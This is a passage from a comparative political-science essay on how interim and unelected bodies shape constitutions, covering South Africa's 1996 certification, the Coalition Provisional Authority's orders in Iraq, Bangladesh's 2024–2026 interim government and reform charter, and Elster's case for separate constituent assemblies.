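The assembly's management committee met within a week of the judgment and decided to negotiate only over what the Court had found wrong, because otherwise every party could have reopened the bargains of May. It agreed to delay the talks until 25 September, since the finding on provincial powers gave it a chance to bring back the IFP. The IFP stayed out, and the assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, well within the three months.

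The Court heard objections again in November, including claims that its first ruling contained errors. The Constitutional Court's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) records that the provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially less. The judges unanimously certified the text on 4 December. President Nelson Mandela signed it six days later, and it took effect on 4 February 1997. There was no referendum because the interim constitution called for one only in a deadlock.

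The first refusal caused no political crisis, partly because most parties accepted the Court's authority and the judges had said the faults would be easy to correct. The March amendment probably helped too. Without it, the parties might have spent the next few months arguing over whether parliament had to dissolve.

### Unelected negotiators and an elected assembly

The obvious objection is that unelected negotiators set 34 principles that limited what the first parliament chosen by all South Africans could write into the constitution. The Court itself described the negotiators as "un-mandated" and said their interim constitution had no claim to lasting legitimacy. In France in 1945, voters had at least approved the limits on their assembly in a referendum. South Africans could choose between parties in 1994, but they had no way to reject the principles.

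The Court replied that the principles set boundaries and left the choices inside them to the assembly. Within those boundaries, the drafters could drop or change anything in the interim constitution, and the judges refused to rule on whether those choices were wise. The old government still controlled the state in 1993, and without guarantees it might never have agreed to the election that produced the assembly. The principles also governed the making of only one text. Once the Court had certified it, nobody could use them to challenge it again, and later parliaments could change the constitution through its own amendment rules.

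This is a good defence of the broad principles, most of which a democratic assembly would probably have adopted anyway. It works less well for the principle on provincial powers, which tied the elected drafters to the negotiators' division of power and was one reason the first text failed. The two principles that preserved the coalition until 1999 were more terms of a political deal than constitutional principles, and the only real argument for them is that the deal depended on them. The NP itself soon gave up the place in government that they protected, announcing on 9 May 1996, the day after it voted for the new constitution, that it would leave the coalition.

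## Iraq 2003–2005: decrees by an occupying authority that outlived it

Iraq, like South Africa, wrote its constitution in two stages, with an interim text that set the procedure for the permanent one. But the process began under a foreign occupier, which issued about a hundred orders with the force of law before Iraqis had elected anyone. Those orders stayed in force unless a later Iraqi government repealed them.

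American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government within weeks. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer, then governed the country until 28 June 2004. Its legal status was unclear. The Congressional Research Service report *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)* describes competing explanations of how it was established and does not determine whether it was an American federal agency.

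### What an occupier may change

Bremer signed Regulation 1 on 16 May 2003, claiming for the CPA "all executive, legislative and judicial authority necessary to achieve its objectives". He cited United Nations Security Council Resolution 1483, which the Council adopted six days later. GJPI's *Status of Coalition Provisional Authority Regulations, Orders, Memoranda and Notices* notes that the official gazette later printed the regulation with the date changed to 23 May.

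The law of occupation gives an occupier much less power than Bremer claimed. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupier must restore public order while "respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". It holds the territory by force and for a limited time, so it is supposed to keep existing laws in place and leave the larger choices to whoever governs next. *The Rights and Responsibilities of Occupying Powers*, Sir Michael Wood's statement for the later British inquiry into the war, explains that an occupier may make some changes for public order and safety but may not impose wide-reaching reforms of government or major economic reforms.

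The Security Council can give an occupier more power than this. Wood, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, thought Resolution 1483 did so by authorising reform and reconstruction. Brown, writing shortly before the handover in *The Fate of CPA Orders in Iraq after June 30* (2008), considered the CPA's reading of its powers expansive and sometimes implausible. Both views have some support in the resolution. It called on the CPA to promote Iraqis' welfare through "effective administration" and, in the next paragraph, called on everyone concerned to comply with the Hague Regulations.

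By early June 2004, Brown had counted 89 orders, on subjects from banking and the media to traffic and intellectual property. The last order, number 100, came about three weeks later. The CPA drafted most of them in secret and almost all in English, and published Arabic translations only after the orders had taken effect.

British lawyers checked the draft orders because the United Kingdom was also an occupying power. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one of them wrote in February 2004 that they had largely kept the orders within the law. But he also listed several orders that the CPA might not have had the authority to make, or on which it had not consulted the UN's representative as Resolution 1483 required.

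### Order 39: foreign investment

Under Saddam Hussein, only Iraqis and resident citizens of other Arab countries could set up or invest in Iraqi companies. The CPA's Order 39, of September 2003, let foreigners own up to 100 per cent of a business, mostly on the same terms as Iraqis, and take their profits abroad. It excluded natural resources, banking and insurance, and did not let foreigners own land.

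The law of occupation alone would hardly allow this, because opening most of an economy to foreign ownership is a major reform that public order did not require. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had already advised that occupiers could not impose "major structural economic reforms" without specific UN authorisation, in a memo that Global Policy Forum quotes. The order's legality therefore depends on whether Resolution 1483 gave that authorisation. Wood lists the draft among the legal problems his office faced but does not say whether it was lawful. A companion plan to privatise state companies met stronger resistance. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain told the CPA that only a representative Iraqi government should lead reform on that scale, and the CPA never issued the privatisation order.

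Order 39 lasted about three years. Iraq's elected parliament revoked it by name in the Investment Law of 2006, which is available in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*. The new law kept much of the policy. It gave foreign and Iraqi investors the same privileges, let foreigners take their capital and proceeds out of the country, and excluded oil extraction, banking and insurance. It also gave Iraqi workers priority in hiring. Projects approved under earlier laws kept their exemptions.

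The CPA's first draft may have shaped what Iraqi legislators considered normal. But a government rebuilding after a war had its own reasons to want foreign investment, and might have written a similar law without Order 39.

### Order 17: immunity for contractors

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) first gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts in 2003. On 27 June 2004, a day before it dissolved, it issued a longer version to apply after the handover (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004). Iraqi authorities could not arrest, detain or try contractors for acts they performed under their contracts unless the state that had sent them waived this protection. If that state certified that a contractor had acted within the contract, Iraqi courts had to treat the certificate as conclusive. In practice, the government that had hired a guard could decide whether an Iraqi judge would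 hear a case against him.

Immunity for foreign troops is common, and the CPA had a plausible need for some such rule while it governed. An occupier's decree protecting people for acts committed after the occupation ended was much harder to justify. American officials believed Order 17 would remain valid after the handover, but British lawyers doubted it.

A cable from that month, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Amendment of CPA Order No. 17* (2004), explains why the two sides did not sign an agreement. The rules for the incoming Iraqi Interim Government, which was unelected, barred it from making international agreements on the subject. Bremer instead showed the incoming prime minister, Ayad Allawi, a long and a short draft, on the understanding that Allawi would not circulate them among his officials. Allawi chose the long one, which was to stay in force until the last foreign troops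 left, unless Iraqi legislation repealed it first. The limit was meant to stop an unelected government from binding its successors, but it left the matter to an occupier, whose decree bound those successors at least until they could agree to repeal it.

According to Government Executive's *Contractors face prospect of losing immunity in Iraq* (2008), the order drew little attention until September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater fired into a crowd of civilians in Baghdad and killed 17 people. The Iraqi cabinet approved a bill to end the immunity the following month, but parliament did not pass it. The immunity ended through an agreement with the United States, which parliament approved in November 2008 by 149 votes to 35. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) told clients that Iraq would have the primary right to try American contractors from 1 January 2009. Gibson Dunn (2009)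 later reported that Iraq had agreed to delay parts of the change at the American embassy's request. The immunity had lasted more than five years, including over four years after the CPA was dissolved.

### Why the orders stayed in force

A series of continuity clauses kept the CPA's orders in force. Article 26 of the interim constitution of March 2004, commonly called the Transitional Administrative Law, preserved them until later legislation repealed or amended them (ICL, *Law of Administration for the State of Iraq for the Transitional Period*, 2004). In its final order, the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) repeated this rule and passed responsibility for the orders to every later Iraqi government. The permanent constitution of 2005 does not mention the CPA, but Article 130 keeps all existing laws in force until they are annulled or amended.

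Continuity clauses, which keep orders in force until parliament repeals them, favour whoever writes the first rules. Suppose any new law needs 138 votes in a parliament of 275, where 120 members want to keep an order, 120 want to scrap it, and 35 would rather deal with other matters. Under a continuity clause, the order survives because its opponents can't find 138 votes. If it needed renewal instead, it would lapse because its supporters can't find 138 votes either, so whoever drafts the clause decides the outcome without persuading any member.

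The final order also gave later governments a reason to keep the CPA's orders, because it transferred most of Bremer's powers to the prime minister. For instance, the prime minister could now enforce a CPA ban on certain kinds of media activity, subject to appeal to a court. A politician who has just inherited such a power may be slow to abolish it. Brown also noticed that some late orders created regulatory bodies whose CPA-appointed heads were very difficult to remove.

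Still, there is a good argument for keeping the orders in force. The judiciary, the electoral commission and the central bank had begun working under CPA orders, and a sudden repeal could have left them without a legal basis just before an election. France's provisional government kept many Vichy acts in force in 1944 for much the same reason. But the CPA could have distinguished orders that institutions needed from orders that set long-term policy. Its final order set an end date for a committee that reviewed judges, abolishing it on the day of the handover while keeping its past decisions valid. The CPA could also have set Order 39 to expire after the first elected parliament had had time to consider it.

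Some CPA orders stayed legally in force but had little effect in practice. Ali Allawi, a former Iraqi minister quoted by GJPI, wrote that judges were reluctant to apply the more controversial orders and left some "to gather dust". Legal handbooks print CPA amendments beside the older Iraqi laws but usually don't merge them into the text. In the Kurdistan Region, lawyers and officials mostly ignore the orders except on exclusively federal matters. Article 26 protected only orders that the CPA had made "pursuant to its authority under international law", which left room to argue that some had never been valid. According to GJPI's guide, nobody had asked the Federal Supreme Court to rule on this.

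### An interim constitution with fixed dates

The Transitional Administrative Law also settled who would write the permanent constitution. The CPA had at first wanted appointed Iraqis to draft it, but Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most influential Shia cleric, insisted that only elected Iraqis could. An agreement of 15 November 2003, described by the Iraq Inquiry, resolved the dispute by having unelected people write an interim text and an elected assembly write the permanent one. It also set 30 June 2004 as the date for returning sovereignty.

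The interim text had a weak mandate. The CPA had appointed the Iraqi Governing Council, whose 25 members negotiated the text with CPA officials and signed it on 8 March 2004. The council's decisions had no legal force without Bremer's agreement, and Iraqis never voted on the text.

The Transitional Administrative Law gave the elected National Assembly until 15 August 2005 to finish a draft. A referendum would follow by 15 October, a general election by 15 December and a new government by 31 December. If voters rejected the draft, or the assembly missed the August deadline without asking for more time, the assembly would dissolve and a newly elected one would have up to a year to try again. This was close to the French rule of 1945.

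The assembly could get only one extension, of six months, which would have moved its deadline to 15 February 2006. Its president had to request it by 1 August, with the support of a majority of members. The parties therefore had to choose between no delay and a six-month delay two weeks before the original deadline, when they did not yet know whether they would finish on time.

The interim law also required a majority of voters nationwide to approve the constitution, which would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of the 18 provinces rejected it. Kurdish leaders had pressed for this rule because three provinces had Kurdish majorities. If three provinces cast 300,000 votes each, for example, and 200,000 people in each voted no, those 600,000 people could block a constitution that everyone else in the country supported.

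### The summer of 2005

Iraqis elected the National Assembly on 30 January 2005, but most Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the old state, did not vote because of a boycott and violence. They won fewer than 20 of the 275 seats. The parties took about three months to form a government, and the assembly did not set up its constitutional drafting committee until May. Only two of the committee's 55 members were Sunni Arabs. Fifteen more Sunni Arabs, none of them elected, joined in early July, about six weeks before the draft was due.

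Some members of the committee wanted more time, but American officials pressed them to keep to the schedule, and the assembly did not request the extension by 1 August. That month the main bargaining moved to private meetings between Shia and Kurdish leaders, which largely excluded the Sunni negotiators.

The parties had no finished draft on 15 August, so the assembly voted to give itself another week instead of dissolving. It received an incomplete text shortly before midnight on 22 August, and the leaders kept negotiating. A member read a fuller draft to the assembly on 28 August, but the assembly never voted on it. In September the drafters made further changes, including removing an article that guaranteed the rights in human-rights treaties Iraq had ratified. Under the default rule, the drafters stood to lose their seats if they missed the deadline, but the rule turned out to be weak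 because they could change the date and no court stopped them.

Early in October the assembly also tried to change the ratification rules to make its own draft harder to reject. It decided that a provincial veto would need two-thirds of all registered voters, so anyone who stayed at home would count against the "no" side, while approval would still depend only on the votes cast. The assembly reversed this within days, after the United Nations objected.

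Three days before the referendum on the constitution, Shia and Kurdish leaders made a deal with the Iraqi Islamic Party, a Sunni group. The next parliament would appoint a committee to propose amendments within four months, and parliament could adopt them by an absolute majority, subject to another referendum. In return, the party told its supporters to vote yes. Officials had already printed copies of the constitution for the public, so many people voted without having seen the final text.

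### The October referendum

On 15 October nearly 79 per cent of voters approved the constitution, on a turnout of about 63 per cent. Provinces were deeply divided. In Anbar, a mostly Sunni Arab province, about 97 per cent voted no, and in Salahuddin about 82 per cent did. A veto required a two-thirds no vote in three provinces, and the constitution passed because only 55 per cent voted no in Nineveh, which has a mixed population.

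The veto helped the Sunni Arabs, because without it the other parties would have had little reason to offer them a deal in October. But it was counted by province, and Sunni Arabs in Nineveh shared theirs with Kurds and other groups, while the Kurds were a large majority in three provinces. The promised amendments were subject to the same veto, so voters in those three provinces could have blocked any change they disliked. The committee responsible for proposing the amendments missed its four-month deadline, and none of its proposals reached a referendum.

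### Was the haste worth it?

The case for returning sovereignty quickly is strong, because the occupation angered many Iraqis and increased support for the insurgency, and every extra month would have let the CPA issue more orders. When the United States considered postponing the June 2004 handover, British officials warned that a delay would damage the coalition's credibility in Iraq and abroad. The CPA left two days ahead of schedule.

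The same argument less clearly justifies the August 2005 deadline, because Iraq by then had an elected government and a six-month extension would not have put Bremer back in charge. Defenders of the schedule feared that a delay would look like failure and encourage the insurgents. They could also argue that six more months might not have settled the parties' substantive disagreements over federalism and oil. An early election was also one way to bring in Sunni Arabs, who had very few seats in the assembly.

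Haste does seem to have caused some of the damage. The constitution requires the federal and regional governments to manage oil from "present" fields together, but it doesn't clearly settle who controls new ones. The Kurdistan Region concluded that it could manage new fields itself and signed contracts with foreign companies. Baghdad considered those contracts void. More time might have produced clearer wording, but the parties may have chosen a vague phrase because they could not agree on a clear one.

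The exclusion of Sunni Arabs is stronger evidence against the deadline, because more time would have helped. Their negotiators had only just joined the committee, and an extension would have given them about seven months on it instead of six weeks. The schedule also failed to deliver a permanent government on time. The interim law remained in force until May 2006, according to PA-X's *Law of Administration for the State of Iraq for the Transitional Period* (2004), nearly five months after it was due to be replaced. Sunni Arabs voted in large numbers in the December 2005 election, but the constitution had already passed by then.

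## Bangladesh 2024–2026: an unelected interim government and its reform charter

An interim government under Muhammad Yunus ran Bangladesh from August 2024 to February 2026 and issued 133 ordinances, which are laws the executive may make while parliament is not sitting. Under the constitution, ordinances lapse unless the next parliament passes them within 30 days of its first session, whereas the occupiers' orders in Iraq stayed in force unless a later government repealed them. The interim government also negotiated a charter of constitutional reforms, won a referendum on it and tried to commit the next parliament to a timetable for carrying it out. That parliament kept most of the ordinances but did not follow the plan for constitutional reform.

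### How the interim government took office

From 1996, Bangladesh's constitution required a nonpartisan caretaker government to take over before each election and hold it within 90 days. Parliament abolished the system in 2011, when Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League was prime minister. *Annual Review of Constitution-Building* (Abebe, Hickey et al.) describes increasing manipulation and violence in the next three elections, all of which her party won.

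In July 2024, student protests over quotas for government jobs grew into a revolt against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. As many as 1,400 people died. Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August, and student leaders, opposition politicians and the military agreed to dissolve parliament and form an interim government. Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, took office three days later as chief adviser, the equivalent of prime minister. His cabinet consisted of technocrats, civil society figures and student representatives.

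The constitution did not provide for an interim government, and with parliament dissolved, nobody could amend it. It also required an election within 90 days of a dissolution. The president obtained an advisory opinion from the Supreme Court that he could appoint an interim government anyway. In November 2024 the unelected cabinet approved an ordinance that set very loose limits on its own power. According to Abebe and colleagues, the ordinance let the chief adviser stay until he called an election and choose as many advisers as he liked, and it protected everything the government did from legal challenge.

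The interim government's political justification was the uprising. A later order, quoted by Time News BD, declared that the revolt had expressed the sovereign will of the people and that the government had won recognition at home and abroad. Yet Yunus did not suspend the old constitution. His government legislated under the rules of the state that the uprising had overthrown, and its opponents later used those rules against it.

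### What the ordinances covered

Article 93 of the constitution allows ordinances when parliament is not in session and "circumstances exist which render immediate action necessary" (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Fate of 133 Ordinances*). Many of the 133 ordinances dealt with ordinary government business, such as failing banks, cyber security, wetlands, criminal procedure and the civil courts.

Other laws changed how the state worked, and Prothom Alo's *Setbacks in institutional reforms* describes several. One created a council, led by the chief justice, to recommend Supreme Court judges. Another moved control over the posting, promotion and discipline of lower-court judges to a secretariat under the chief justice. The government also made enforced disappearance a crime, let the National Human Rights Commission investigate the security forces, and widened the powers of the Anti-Corruption Commission.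 A bank rescue law meets the "immediate action" test more easily than a new way of choosing judges. But under Hasina the courts and watchdogs had served the ruling party, and the interim government had reason to doubt that an elected successor would give up control of them voluntarily.

It also amended the anti-terrorism law and banned the activities of the Awami League.

### The commissions and the July National Charter

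From October 2024 the government appointed commissions to propose reforms to the police, the courts, health, the media and other subjects. The nine-member Constitutional Reform Commission, led by the political scientist Ali Riaz, surveyed tens of thousands of households and took written submissions from the parties. Its January 2025 report included proposals for a ten-year limit for prime ministers, the return of caretaker governments at election time, and a second chamber of parliament.

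A seven-member National Consensus Commission, chaired by Yunus with Riaz as his deputy, then negotiated with the parties. It sent 166 recommendations to 38 parties and alliances and held 47 meetings with 32 of them in the first round, according to Dhaka Tribune's *What's in the July National Charter draft?*. The commission dropped proposals that the large parties would not accept. For instance, proportional representation for the main chamber was popular, but the large parties resisted it, so the reformers proposed it only for the new upper house.

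The parties signed the resulting July National Charter on 17 October 2025. Of its 84 proposals, 47 needed constitutional amendments and the rest needed only laws, ordinances or executive orders. Abebe and colleagues count 17 signatory parties, while other counts have 24 signing that day and two more later.

Most of the proposals carried a note of dissent from at least one party. The most important dissents came from the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which had been the main opposition under Hasina and expected to win the coming election. It did not want the constitution to create the council for appointing judges, and said it would deal with appointments in an ordinary law. The charter would also fill the 100-seat upper house, which was to approve all future constitutional amendments, according to each party's share of the national vote. The BNP objected to this and wanted members of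 parliament to elect the upper house.

The February 2026 election shows how much the method of choosing the upper house mattered. The BNP won just under 50 per cent of the vote but 209 of the 300 directly elected seats. Under the charter, it would have had about 50 seats in the upper house and would probably have needed some outside votes to amend the constitution. If members of parliament had chosen the upper house in proportion to their own numbers, the BNP would have had about 70 seats there and needed no outside votes. Its stance on the upper house fits the pattern of institutional self-dealing, although many other countries also elect their second chambers indirectly.

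The government excluded the Awami League from the talks. Khan (2026), in *Bangladesh's Broken Constitutional Moment Part II*, adds that the smaller Jatiya Party was also left out and that no women sat on the consensus commission. The student-led National Citizen Party took part in the talks but boycotted the signing, partly because the charter obliged no one to carry it out. The negotiators had deliberately postponed the question of how to adopt the reforms until the parties had settled their content, because they feared that a quarrel over adoption would wreck agreement on the reforms themselves.

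### The implementation order and the referendum

The government tried to fill this gap on 13 November 2025 with an order that President Mohammed Shahabuddin signed. A panel of retired judges and lawyers had worked on the draft. BSS's *Gazette of “July National Charter (Constitutional Reform) Implementation Order, 2025” issued* (2025), a summary by the state news agency, sets out the procedure:

1. Voters would decide on the order and the charter's constitutional proposals on the day of the general election.
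2. If they voted yes, the new members of parliament would take two oaths and also serve as a Constitutional Reform Council, which was to meet within 30 days of the election results.
3. The council would have 180 working days to reform the constitution in line with the charter. It could approve changes by a majority of its total membership, with a quorum of 60 for its meetings.
4. The council's text would be final, with no further vote by parliament or the public.

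This was a constituent legislature, like the South African parliament of 1994. The reformers wanted one because Bangladeshi courts had struck down earlier constitutional amendments that parliament had passed in the normal way. They hoped that a body with a direct mandate to remake the constitution would be safer from challenge. But the order, as BSS summarised it, set no consequence if the council missed its deadline or never met. The French assembly of 1945 and the South African one both faced new elections if they failed.

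The ballot asked voters whether they consented to the order and to four sets of proposals:

- A caretaker government, the election commission and other constitutional bodies would be set up as the charter provided.
- Parliament would gain a 100-member upper house, filled in proportion to the parties' votes, and constitutional amendments would need its majority.
- The winning parties would have to carry out 30 proposals on which the parties had agreed, including a limit on the prime minister's time in office, more women in parliament and greater judicial independence.
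- The parties would carry out the charter's other reforms as they had promised.

Voters could give only a single yes or no to all of this. On 12 February 2026, 47.2 million people voted yes, 68.3 per cent of the valid votes. Turnout was 60 per cent, and almost one ballot in ten was blank or invalid.

The reforms won nearly ten million more votes than the BNP did on the same day, but it is harder to tell which reforms people wanted. The ballot combined contested proposals with agreed ones, so someone who supported caretaker governments but disliked the upper house could not express that. French voters in 1945 could at least answer their two questions separately. Khan also cites the lawyer Sara Hossain, who observed that citizens could not describe the thirty proposals they were endorsing.

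### What parliament did with the ordinances

The law minister, Md Asaduzzaman, laid all 133 ordinances before the new parliament when it first met on 12 March. Parliament had 30 days, until 10 April, to decide on them. A special committee spent part of that time sorting them, and parliament then passed 91 bills in six days, 31 of them on a single day. *Lawmakers pass 91 bills to decide 120 ordinances* (2026) reports that parliament approved 113 ordinances, repealed seven and let 13 lapse without a vote.

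The minister gave slightly different figures two days later. BSS's *Parliament passed 97 of 133 ordinances unchanged* (2026) reports his count as 97 ordinances passed without changes, 13 passed with amendments, seven dropped and 16 held back for further review. On either count, more than four-fifths became permanent law. Parliament had to vote for each of these, so none became permanent by default. But there was little scrutiny; the minister himself said that three or four ordinances had been discussed in detail.

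Most of the ordinances that failed would have limited the government. Parliament repealed those on the judicial appointments council, the Supreme Court's secretariat and the human rights commission. Those on enforced disappearances, the Anti-Corruption Commission and a police commission lapsed. Thirty-two parties, including the BNP, had agreed to the court secretariat in the consensus talks. The BNP had also said it wanted an ordinary law on appointing judges instead of a constitutional provision, but it then repealed such a law.

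The government said it supported these aims but needed time to consult and write better laws. This was plausible in April, since some people who favoured a stronger Anti-Corruption Commission also thought the ordinance had weaknesses. Later events made it less plausible. In July the government published a new bill on disappearances which, according to DW's *Is Bangladesh backtracking on post-Hasina reforms?* (2026), gave investigations to the police instead of the human rights commission. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) argues that three laws parliament approved in September reversed rights protections and broke the BNP's promises of reform.

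But parliament kept some of the interim government's most forceful measures. Khan points out that it turned the anti-terrorism ordinance used to ban the Awami League into a statute. He argues that an unelected government could at least defend such a ban as a temporary emergency measure, and that parliament removed this defence by making the ban permanent. A bill on a museum of the uprising originally had an outside expert chair the museum's board, but parliament gave the post to a government minister, and the opposition walked out.

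One of the 13 ordinances that expired under the lapse rule was the legal basis for the referendum, which had already taken place. Ministers said such provisions could return as new bills, but the status of what officials had done under the expired ones was unclear. A clause that kept completed acts valid after an ordinance expired could have prevented some of this uncertainty.

### The council that never met

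When the new members of parliament were sworn in on 17 February, the 208 BNP members present took the parliamentary oath but refused the one for the reform council. Salahuddin Ahmed, who had led the BNP's team in the charter talks, explained that the constitution contained no such council and did not state who could administer its oath, as The Financial Express' *BNP MPs won’t take oath as members of Constitution Reform Council* reported. An 11-party alliance led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, which now included the National Citizen Party, took both oaths. Its 77 seats would have met the council's quorum but were far short of a majority in parliament.

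The council did not meet. On 3 March the High Court agreed to examine whether the implementation order, the council's oath and the referendum ordinance were lawful. That month Ahmed, by then home minister, called the order "a document of endless deception" in parliament.

In July parliament instead set up a 12-member committee, chaired by Ahmed, to recommend constitutional amendments. The opposition walked out, insisting on the council that voters had approved, and none of its members has joined the committee. *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026) reported on 3 December that the committee had met 11 times and hoped to finish its report that month. The committee is considering the BNP's manifesto alongside the charter, including proposals that are not in the charter. If the reform council had met on schedule, it would now be close to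 its deadline for finishing the entire reform.

### How far the plan could bind an elected parliament

Asaduzzaman gave the government's legal case at a seminar on 1 December, reported in *Interim govt's referendum ordinance was 'beyond legal authority', says law minister* (2026). He said the constitution did not allow an order or an ordinance to make changes of this kind, and that nobody had consulted him about the referendum ordinance although he was attorney general at the time. He considers the charter a memorandum of understanding that binds the parties morally, and thinks a party that wins a majority may act on the dissents it recorded. He said the BNP, which replaced the interim government in power, accepted "three and a half" of the four ballot questions. The Awami League's *Constitutional Supremacy and the Limits of Executive Law-Making in Bangladesh* (2026) also argues that the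 order exceeds the constitution, though the interim government had banned that party.

Riaz disagrees. He told DW that the council and its 180 days were "time-bound commitments" and that the failure to honour them was "deeply regrettable". His side has a good democratic argument, because the ballot question named the order and more than two-thirds of voters said yes on the same day they elected the parliament. Parliament can reasonably refuse instructions from an unelected cabinet, but the referendum makes refusal harder to justify.

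The BNP probably has the stronger legal argument, since Yunus had kept a constitution with no place for the council. But that doesn't explain why, by early December, the party had neither amended the constitution to create the council nor used the ordinary procedure under Article 142 to pass the charter's proposals. It held more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to do either. The BNP would have dominated the council as well, so it had little to fear from the body itself. By not creating it, the party avoided a deadline and a duty to adopt an upper house that it might not control.

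Khan puts more weight on the Awami League's absence from the talks. He argues that the League's supporters have no reason to accept a constitution written without their party, and that the settlement will stay unstable until they do. He may well prove right in the long run, but the League's absence doesn't explain why the plan stalled in 2026, because the party that stopped it had been in the negotiations from the beginning.

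A better explanation is that the charter the parties signed covered the content of the reforms but not their implementation, so the BNP could accept the charter and reject the order without contradicting its signature. South Africa's negotiators, by contrast, had settled the procedure and the principles together. Bangladesh's members of parliament also had an older procedure to fall back on, unlike France's deputies after the 1945 referendum set aside the laws of 1875.

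The ordinances are weak evidence that an interim government can bind its successor. The new parliament may have kept 113 of them because it wanted similar laws anyway and passing a finished text is less work than writing one. When the interim government tried to restrict its successor's power, it needed that successor's consent, even with the backing of a referendum. The size of the BNP's victory made that consent harder to get. If no party had won two-thirds of the seats, the new government would have needed opposition votes for any amendment under Article 142, and it might have found a council that could decide by simple majority much more attractive.

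## Should those who govern also draft? The argument, Nepal's failure and the data

Bangladesh's reformers wanted members of parliament to also serve as a reform council, and South Africa's parliament wrote a constitution while it passed ordinary laws. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) advises against combining legislating and constitution-writing. He recommends that a specially convened assembly write the constitution and that the legislature not have a central part in ratifying it.

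### The case for a separate assembly

The most practical argument is that a body that also governs has less time to draft the constitution. Elster contrasts this with the cardinals electing a pope, who may do no other work until they finish.

Elster also expects drafters to favour the institution they sit in. In *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* (2015), he gives an example from 1814 that is cruder than most. After Napoleon's defeat, the victorious allies would accept a new regime only if it looked like the French nation's own choice, so they needed the senate to ask for one. The senators used this bargaining power to draft a constitution that gave themselves strong political powers and extravagant economic privileges. The draft angered the public so much that the new king, Louis XVIII, was able to defeat their plans.

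Eastern Europe after 1989 offers a better test, because the bodies that wrote the constitutions Elster studied there all served as ordinary legislatures too. If they favoured themselves, they should have kept presidents weak, and outside Poland they did. Poland's stronger presidency came out of talks between the communist government and the opposition, not from a democratic assembly. The legislatures also kept their own structure, with one chamber in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria and two in Poland and Romania. But most of these countries got strong constitutional courts, which doesn't fit the theory. In Hungary, communist leaders had wanted such a court to protect them if they lost the first free election, so fear of losing power could produce a check on the legislature.

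Partisan choices also do more harm in a constitution than in an ordinary law, because they are harder to reverse. A party in parliament that expects to lose power someday has reason to hold back, but drafters have less to fear from the next majority. Impartial drafters therefore matter a great deal, but it doesn't follow that a separate assembly would supply them. Elster himself doubts that anyone can identify impartial people in advance. He considers education, age and property as qualifications, and finds no good reason to think that any of them makes people more public-spirited.

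### Philadelphia and Paris

Elster's main model is the convention that met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. Its members worked in private on a single document while the Continental Congress handled ordinary business in New York, then disbanded. Elster observes that such a convention has no enduring "self" for the constitution to bind. By the same reasoning, its members had no lasting institution of their own to strengthen.

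The delegates did have other interests. When the convention discussed paying future senators, Benjamin Franklin pointed out that some of the younger delegates would probably become senators. He proposed paying them no salary, so that nobody could accuse the delegates of creating comfortable jobs for themselves. His motion failed by six votes to five. Small states won equal weight in the Senate by threatening to leave, and slave states won constitutional protection for slavery the same way. In Elster's view, the first concession has distorted American politics to the present day and the second caused massive and lasting injustice. Using a separate convention kept a sitting legislature's interest out of the drafting, but it did nothing about the interests of the states.

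The French National Constituent Assembly of 1789–1791 was far larger, with about 1,200 members according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, the opening chapter of the volume by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues. It also governed while it drafted. Archontology's *France*, a reference page on its presidents, records that the assembly abolished monastic vows and passed a new constitution for the clergy in 1790. After the king tried to flee in June 1791, the assembly put its decrees into force without his consent and held full legislative and executive authority until mid-September.

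The French constitution took more than two years, compared with four months in Philadelphia. The double role probably accounts for some of the difference, but so do the assembly's size and the revolution going on around it.

### The rule of 1791

In May 1791 the French assembly was about to debate the rules for elections and for the future legislature, where many of its members could hope to sit. On 16 May Maximilien Robespierre, a radical deputy, moved that no member of the assembly could be elected to the next legislature.

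In his speech, printed in the parliamentary record *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du Corps législatif*, he compared the members to a judge, who steps aside from a case in which he has even an indirect interest. He argued that the members could decide impartially only if the outcome no longer affected their careers. They also had to be above suspicion, he said, because respect for new laws depended on respect for the people who made them.

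Robespierre then answered two objections that still apply to rules of this kind. Some members thought the next legislature would need experienced people to guide it. He replied that a nation of 25 million could surely find 720 capable representatives, and that many citizens who had followed the assembly's work from outside knew the new laws just as well. Others said the rule would restrict voters' choice. He pointed out that the assembly had already set conditions for standing for election, and asked whether these members had objected then. He added that the members were all exhausted after two years and ought to make way for fresh successors.

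The motion to bar members of the assembly from re-election passed almost unanimously, according to André's *Adoption d'un décret portant que les membres de l'Assemblée ne peuvent être réélus*. The assembly declined to extend the rule to later legislatures. Elster thinks real enthusiasm for self-sacrifice played a part, along with vanity, malice and, for some members, a wish to derail the revolution.

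The rule came late. Draft articles printed with the same record show that by September 1789 the assembly had already decided that the legislature would have one chamber, sit permanently and serve two-year terms. Members made those choices while they could still hope for seats in it. A bar on future office would work better if drafters knew about it before they agreed to serve.

The bar also had a drawback, because the next legislature contained none of the people who had written the constitution. The constitution collapsed within a year, although war and distrust of the king would have put any legislature under severe strain. The bar covered only one election, and Robespierre himself was back in a national assembly by September 1792.

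Thailand tried something similar in 1997, when it barred the drafters of its constitution from running for office for a period. Ginsburg and colleagues report that electoral corruption revived anyway, and that a coup ended the constitution in 2006 with little protest. Barring drafters from office can remove one motive for writing rules that favor themselves, but later politicians may still not respect those rules.

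### Time limits and closed doors

Drafters with no hope of office can still delay. Elster recommends a time limit because, without one, the group least harmed by waiting can hold out until the others give in.

A deadline can also supply some urgency. Countries seldom write constitutions except after a war, revolution or other crisis. Elster points out that this is awkward, because drafters need calm to think about the distant future but may never agree on anything in calm times. He cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where reform stalled because nobody urgently needed it.

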